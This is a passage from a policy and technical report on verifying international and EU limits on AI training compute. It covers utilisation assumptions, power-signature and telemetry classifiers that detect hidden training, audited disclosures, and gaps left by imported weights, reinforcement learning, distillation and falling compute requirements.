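Every row describes an honest operator. To avoid a false alarm, this operator has to reach at least 42 per cent utilisation for a limit of 10^26, and at least 49.2 per cent, almost exactly the assumed figure, for a limit of 10^25. Ordinary interruptions would make the higher minimum very difficult to reach. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, slow periods after restarts reduced average utilisation by about one-seventh. Unless the operator could document those hours separately, a similar reduction would use up most of the allowance even for the 10^26 limit.

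Option A can also miss hidden work if the assumed figure is too low. Suppose the verifier assumes 50 per cent but the operator can reach 60. Declared work that seems to fill the year would then take only five-sixths of it, leaving enough time for about 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit precision. Assuming a higher figure reduces this risk but causes more false alarms.

Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best achievable efficiency from known results on similar workloads and clusters, or from theoretical models of how data moves between chips. They expect significant uncertainty to remain. To avoid penalizing honest operators, the verifier could help them reach the assumed efficiency and perhaps pay them for doing so, although this would mean sharing technology with a possible rival. The conversion is least reliable where efficiency varies most, and the efficiency of inference for customers can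 vary a great deal with demand.

### Matching physical signatures

Option C avoids the assumption about efficiency. The verifier measures each chip from outside and counts the hours in which its behaviour matches a declared workload. The expected pattern, or signature, might consist of changes in power draw or in the data entering and leaving the chip. (The remaining method, option B, estimates the operations from the chips' power use.)

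Kimpson tested a similar idea with the current probe on a single H200 NVL. The declared work was inference and idling, and training was prohibited. An algorithm learned only from recordings of declared work, then flagged five-second stretches that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson mixed short bursts of training into the inference, the algorithm detected all 188 complete bursts, with a median delay of three seconds.

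The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a low rate for one chip, but 10,000 chips at the same rate would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The verifier could add up the flagged time instead of investigating each alarm. The monitor wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the stretches in which the chip was generating text. If that rate held across 10,000 H100s, the flagged hours would be enough for 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP a year, which is within the allowance for a limit of 10^25 FLOP but exceeds the allowance for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

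These results depend on complete and honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of idle time, so a verifier would notice the mistake. Other mistakes produced no warning. When the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included a kind of work that the algorithm had not learned, the threshold rose and the monitor missed all 188 bursts. Training during the recording session could have a similar effect, even when it made up only about 5 per cent of the threshold recordings. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training work, but this exposes only some of the errors, so supervising the recording session is as important as watching the chip afterwards.

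The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. It also leaves open a problem that Baker and colleagues raise. An operator might be able to complete the declared work in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and the accounts would then overstate the time spent on that work. Baker and colleagues suggest combining options A and C, since a change that makes training more efficient than the verifier assumed might also alter its signature.

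### Ways to verify a workload

Both options assume that the verifier has already confirmed the declared work. Researchers have proposed several methods for this.

| Method | What it can confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running part of the work | The declared code and data produce the recorded result | Exact repetition of inference appears feasible; highly sensitive work needs a secure shared facility |
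| Network taps | Data on the links matches the declared work | The equipment exists; methods for matching the data to workloads are still in development |
| On-chip attestation | The chip ran particular software | Available on a limited scale; not yet secure enough for a treaty |
| Classification | The chip was or was not training | Accurate in small tests; unproven across a datacenter |

The verifier selects a segment of a logged job, re-runs it on a cluster that both parties trust, and compares the results. For a training job, the verifier starts from saved weights, trains on the declared data, and checks that the new weights match the next saved copy. The cluster would process the operator's secrets, so both parties would have to control what leaves it.

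Two runs of the same computation can give slightly different results because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. Random choices and the way a system groups users' requests can also change the output. Baker and colleagues think an operator can make inference exactly repeatable by recording the random seeds, keeping the same groups of requests, and fixing the order of operations. A match is weaker evidence if the code contains needless operations or loads results calculated earlier. The verifier could check that training code has the expected structure, with a forward pass, a backward pass, and a simple rule for updating the weights.

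**Network taps** copy the data that passes over a link. If the operator cannot predict which links the verifier will sample or when, every workload has to match its log entry at all times. The copied data could be confidential, so the comparison with the log would probably also take place in the trusted cluster. Taps would be most informative for work spread over many chips, because those chips have to exchange data.

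**On-chip attestation.** A chip with attestation uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. NVIDIA's recent chips offer this through their confidential computing features, which also protect data during processing. Attestation used to verify a treaty would have to withstand an operator who owns the chip and can take it apart. Kimpson and colleagues note that monitoring firmware with the necessary attestation does not yet exist. FlexHEG, a proposed design, would let chips account for their own operations and prove that they had not performed certain ones, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as early-stage.

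*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what a verifier could learn without trusted firmware. Small test calculations take longer when the chip is also running other work, and delays in reaching memory indicate how full the memory is. These signals could show that a chip is busy, but not whether its work is permitted.

Cryptography might eventually let an operator prove that a calculation took place without revealing the data. But according to Kimpson and colleagues, current proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and operators can pass some proofs of inference with little effort. At a meeting in May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed verification methods including re-running calculations, confidential computing and analog sensors (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

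Some datacenters also use AI chips for other work, such as weather simulations, and this work needs to appear in the accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest moving it to ordinary processors where possible. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could let inspectors examine it.

### Telling training from inference

If an agreement forbids large training runs but places no limit on inference, the verifier could exclude a chip's hours by establishing only that the chip was not training. Unlike inference, training has a backward pass and weight updates, and it takes about three times as much computation per token. These differences affect a chip's power draw, memory use and communication.

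Two studies tested whether software could recognise AI training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used an external probe on a chip's power cable.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
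|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Nine readings, once a second | Electric current, 10 million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA models, in groups of up to eight chips | One H200 NVL |
| Main sample | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads |
| Accuracy | 98.2% for training against everything else | 97% for training, inference and non-AI work |
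| Detection of unfamiliar disguises | 43–87% for the hardest | At least 99% for three types, 48–88% for the fourth |

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained their classifier to recognise them. The classifier could detect every disguise in its training examples, so its results on disguises it had not been trained on are a better guide to its performance in practice. The hardest cases came from an imagined operator with a copy of the classifier.

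The results for groups of chips are more encouraging for a verifier looking for large runs. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, because communication between the chips gave additional clues. It was also over 99 per cent accurate on ordinary workloads run on chip models missing from its training examples. But eight chips are far fewer than a frontier run needs, and all the tests used NVIDIA hardware.

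In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the clearest sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power when the chip updated the weights. Adding a check for this dip raised detection of the hardest disguise to spot to at least 98 per cent. The four disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the same training would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. This makes a hidden run more expensive and gives the verifier more time to notice it.

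Classification still isn't accurate enough to clear a large datacenter under a low limit. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training 3.06 per cent of the time. If this rate held for 10,000 H100s used only for permitted inference, the hours wrongly flagged as training would be enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year. The verifier could clear the facility under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but under a limit of 10^25 FLOP it would have to investigate some of the flagged hours by other means. The verifier can adjust the classifier to flag less permitted work, but may then miss more training.

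The operator controls the software that reports the chip's own readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold for a treaty only if the hardware prevents tampering, signs the readings, and starts up with approved monitoring software. An external probe doesn't rely on the operator's software, but the verifier needs physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site.

Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference could not tell a permitted training run from part of a forbidden one. Some inference is also used for training, such as when a model generates answers that it or another model then learns from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their computations become more alike.

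### Disclosure of compute use by AI companies

A company that already tracks its workloads could publish a summary of them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed regular disclosures to verify that companies were slowing AI development. The companies would keep running their chips but move many of them from research that makes AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers.

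The company would first record the chip-hours, chip type and time of every workload. For research, it would also record the person responsible, the code, the data, and links to any further jobs the work started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and a transcript. It would leave out the transcript where it has promised a customer not to keep one, which protects privacy but gives an auditor less evidence.

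The company would then convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI systems and human reviewers to sort the workloads. Work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. Dean and Larsen concede that this line is hard to draw precisely. In their example of a finished disclosure, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research and 7 per cent is idle, including spare chips and unused new racks. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 7 per cent of capacity is about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so a verifier enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP would need to confirm that those chips were idle.

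A disclosure might appear every two weeks. It would explain the company's methods, estimate the error rate, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and describe perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities research. These projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. If outsiders could judge every description correctly and found nothing wrong in the 30, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than about 9.5 per cent of the compute in that category was misclassified.

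A third-party auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. They expect this to encourage internal checks, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not lying. But executives could still deceive the auditor, and employees could hide work from executives. A company might also leave out compute it uses elsewhere, or gradually stretch its definition of permitted research, without anyone telling an outright lie.

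Dean and Larsen conclude that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to exploit the method's weaknesses. They project that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure.

With such an error, a verifier could still show that a company had cut capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, which is Dean and Larsen's example. The error is much more of a problem for enforcing a limit on a single run. If 6 per cent of chip-hours over a year were unexplained, a verifier could rule out a run above 10^25 FLOP only for a company with at most about 2,700 H100s. The maximum would be about 27,000 for a limit of 10^26 FLOP and 270,000 for 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Six per cent of that capacity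 could perform about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at the H100's 8-bit peak, which is more than any of the proposed limits.

The proposal also relies on national law to punish false reports. This would give a rival state little assurance, because a government might be unwilling to prosecute a company for hiding work that the government itself had ordered. An international version would therefore need inspectors or hardware that both sides trusted. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes similar rules on how companies allocate compute, and recommends moving from domestic to international pacing as early as feasible.

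## What a limit on total compute leaves out

A verifier can correctly show that a facility performed fewer than 10^25 operations and still know little about the model trained there. Governments limit training compute mainly to control what models can do, but a model's abilities also depend on where its weights came from, what data it learned from and how good the training methods were. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model used fewer than a given number of operations doesn't prove that the limit addresses the policy concern.

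### Weights from elsewhere

A developer who starts from an existing model benefits from all the computation used to train it, but the capacity bound includes only the computation the chips on site could have done.

Suppose an operator with 100 H100s downloads Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights Meta has published, and trains it on another 10 billion tokens. By the 6 × P × D rule, this takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a week at 40 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak. The facility's capacity bound for 90 days is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a verifier correctly concludes that it could not have performed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in that time. But Meta had already used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model. The finished model's total training compute is therefore almost four times the threshold, and the facility contributed less than 0.1 per cent of it.

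The verifier could add the missing compute to the bound:

cumulative compute ≤ compute in the imported weights + capacity bound

This works if the verifier knows which weights the operator had. If the operator could have used any published model, the first term alone exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier can't clear any facility, even one with a single chip, under a cumulative limit of that size.

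The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count compute in merged or imported weights towards a model's total, but treat modifications by other companies separately. A company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 100 H100s two years at their 8-bit peak. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

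The European Commission made the criterion relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

A modification much smaller than that can still matter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that fine-tuning and other post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. If a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP gained that much, it would perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Many fine-tuning runs achieve far less, for example because they only change a model's style, but inspectors can't tell from the amount of compute which kind of run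 took place.

The treaty draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training covers larger modifications, but the Llama example uses only a quarter of that amount. The capacity argument is almost useless at this level. Over a one-year window, it can rule out a violation at a facility with one H100 but not at a facility with two. Cutting the limit to 10^22 FLOP would forbid the example run, but one H100 could reach that total in 58 days. Restricting who can obtain the weights of powerful models would address the problem more directly, although it can't recall weights that are already public.

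### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Much of this work is inference. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations if the model trains on every token it generates, and 77 per cent if the developer discards nine answers out of ten.

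Generation can take an even larger share of the chips' time because it tends to use them less efficiently. For example, if the chips run at 10 per cent of their peak while generating and 40 per cent while learning, generation takes 57 per cent of the time when the model learns from every answer, and 93 per cent when the developer discards nine out of ten.

None of this affects the bound for a small facility where the whole run takes place, since the bound includes every operation, but it matters at larger facilities, where a verifier subtracts permitted inference from capacity. Generating answers for customers and generating them for training involve the same kind of computation, so a verifier could subtract part of a forbidden run by mistake. Classifiers that detect training from its weight updates have less evidence to work with when those updates happen on other chips or at another site.

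The proposal to put chips in pods with slow outside links has a similar weakness. It assumes that a pod has to exchange gradients to contribute to a large run, but a pod that only generates answers can contribute by sending out text, which the link has to allow. The pod needs updated weights from time to time, so inspectors would have to control what the operator loads during the permitted fast transfers. They would also need records of where the generated text went.

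Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its annex doesn't list reinforcement learning separately, but the rule appears to cover the compute used both to generate answers and to update the model. Developers can leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score the answers.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone, for three reasons:

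- The research linking compute to performance mostly concerns pre-training.
- Fine-tuning adds little to the total.
- Developers fine-tune the same model many times, so repeated measurement would be a burden.

The second reason depends on how developers divide compute between pre-training and later training. The most compute that Heim and Koessler knew of a developer using for fine-tuning was about 14 per cent of pre-training compute, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. More recent figures suggest that the share can be higher. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues estimate 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a difference of about a third of V3's compute. This comparison is very rough because both estimates have only one significant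 figure, and it may not apply to other developers. If the share is anywhere near a third, though, counting only pre-training leaves out a substantial part of the training compute.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use models to write text for pre-training and fine-tuning. In distillation, they train a smaller model (the student) on the output of a more capable one (the teacher).

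If a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student model on a trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1-405B, the student's compute total can change by a factor of hundreds depending on how a law counts the compute used to train Llama and generate those tokens.

| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Where this count applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | EU, if the generated text is public |
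| Training the student and generating the text | 8.6 × 10^23 | EU, if the generated text is not public |
| Both of these and training the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 | Aguirre's proposal |

The student is the same in every row, but the highest count is about 800 times the lowest. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That is fair to honest developers, but it makes the count a less reliable indicator of what the student can do.

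A capacity bound can't settle which count is right. If another company generated the text, the student's developer could finish the run on 100 H100s in about two weeks, and the bound for that facility would correctly exclude compute used elsewhere. By the first count, this student would still fall below the EU's threshold if the threshold were halved or even cut tenfold. A rule aimed at distillation would have to restrict training on powerful models' outputs or require developers to test the student.

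### Better algorithms and falling limits

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a limit that is supposed to track that capability has to fall at the same rate:

limit after t years = original limit / g^t

A facility with capacity bound B stays below the falling limit for this many years:

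years of exemption = ln(original limit / B) / ln(g)

The example facility's 1,000 H100s can perform at most 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. This is well below a limit of 10^26 FLOP, so a verifier can clear the facility. The exemption lasts about 20 months if g is 3, or just over a year if g is 6.

| Years after the limit is set | Limit if g = 3 (FLOP) | Most H100s a verifier can clear | Limit if g = 6 (FLOP) | Most H100s a verifier can clear |
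|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 6,500 | 10^26 | 6,500 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2,200 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 720 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 240 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 30 |

These maximums assume a 90-day window. With a one-year window they would be about a quarter as large.

The rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance is uncertain. MIRI uses about threefold a year. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger models and more data. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. A factor of 6 a year is slightly above this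 range, but the study measured how well models predict text, and progress in reinforcement learning could reduce the compute needed for practical abilities at a different rate.

Falling prices compound the effect. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming a low rental price for chips, and cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. If that continued and g were 3, the same capability would cost about $1 million after three years. Many more organisations could then afford it, so inspectors would have more facilities to check as well as a lower limit to enforce.

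Koopmanschap and Barten call the limit at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that monitoring known facilities has no fixed breaking point because inspectors monitor each chip individually, though the cost rises as more facilities are covered. Tracking new chips from the factory also continues to work, although a theft in transit matters more when a violation needs fewer chips. Secret chip factories are infeasible today but could become easier to build if simpler chips were enough. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden datacenters to fail first.

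### Whether a limit should rise or fall

The calculation assumes that the limit tracks a fixed level of capability. A treaty to prevent anyone from building a particular kind of system needs such a limit. The EU's law has a different aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission says this level isn't fixed and expects it to change over time.

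When the best models improve, the EU's approach can therefore justify a higher threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission had not committed to this, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

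A higher limit would make it easy to rule out frontier-scale training at more facilities, but it would also exempt models powerful enough to have concerned legislators when they set the original limit. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what regulators have learned about such models. Heim and Koessler would raise a limit if the models it covers proved to pose little risk, or if it placed heavy duties on small developers. They also think regulators should consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks and failures. Either factor could justify raising or lowering the limit.

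### Compute as a proxy for capability

Heim and Koessler give the fullest case for compute limits. Developers can calculate training compute easily, and they usually know roughly how much they will need before they start, because they have to reserve chips and money. This allows EU law to require developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, even if training has not begun and nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

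Training a model with less compute generally makes it less capable if the algorithm and design stay the same, whereas a developer might lower its score on a particular test without losing much capability. Cloud providers can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Training with a lot of compute is expensive, so a limit mostly affects organisations that can afford to comply.

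Total compute is an imprecise guide to how dangerous a model is. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to improve its abilities, and better abilities tend to increase the risk, but none of these relationships is exact. Larger models have performed worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Some abilities appear suddenly as error falls gradually, or only seem to because the test gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Risk also depends on who uses the model and what defences exist.

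Some large training runs may raise little general concern. The Commission's guidelines give the examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. These exceed the 10^23 FLOP compute criterion for general-purpose models but aren't general-purpose. Heim and Koessler also acknowledge the opposite case, in which a model trained with little compute poses a serious risk. They argue that regulators should use a compute limit only as an initial filter to choose models for closer examination, then decide on safety measures based on tests and risk assessments.

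*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes limits based on compute, capability and risk. It argues that compute is too indirect a measure of risk to be used directly for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to pause development.

A treaty can prohibit every training run above a compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends using compute this way, arguing that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. It recommends that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, using capability tests to calibrate it. The argument for a limit is strong when the main fear is an unfamiliar failure in a very capable system. It is much weaker for fine-tuned and distilled models, because their compute may be low even if an ordinary test would reveal the danger.

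The Commission still considers compute the most suitable criterion for now, but calls it an imperfect proxy. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adapt. In 2026, tens of models were about to pass a threshold adopted in 2024, which suggests that regulators may have less time than Heim and Koessler expected. However, the number of models above the threshold reflects larger budgets as well as any change in how well compute tracks risk.

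### Lower limits and other rules

Lowering the limit directly counters algorithmic progress, until methods improve again. It does much less about the other gaps.

| Gap | Effect of a lower limit | Other rules that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Restores the limit's original strength for a time | Scheduled revisions based on capability tests |
| Fine-tuning of imported weights | Covers larger modifications, misses small ones | Security for weights, tests of modified models |
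| Reinforcement learning split across sites | Covers more runs if officials count generation everywhere | Records of how developers use generated text |
| Distillation | Covers larger students, misses small ones | Restrictions on training with a powerful model's output |
| Small models for dangerous specialised tasks | Covers some, along with many harmless models | Limits for particular fields, capability tests |
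| More computation when a model is in use | None | Rules on inference and deployment |

The US executive order included a specialised limit, a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The last row covers models that perform better with more computation per answer. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but think international agreements may later need to cover inference or post-training. Ideally, they would restrict dangerous development and deployment by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use pre-training compute as a stand-in because researchers don't yet understand safety well enough for that.

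Capability tests also require more access than counting chips does. According to Scher and Thiergart, the verifier has to ensure that the operator presents the right model, that neither side can steal the other's secrets during the test, and that the test measures what it should. Confidential computing on existing chips could help with the first two, but may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Inspectors can test only the models they know about, so an agreement based on capability would still need a way to detect undeclared training.
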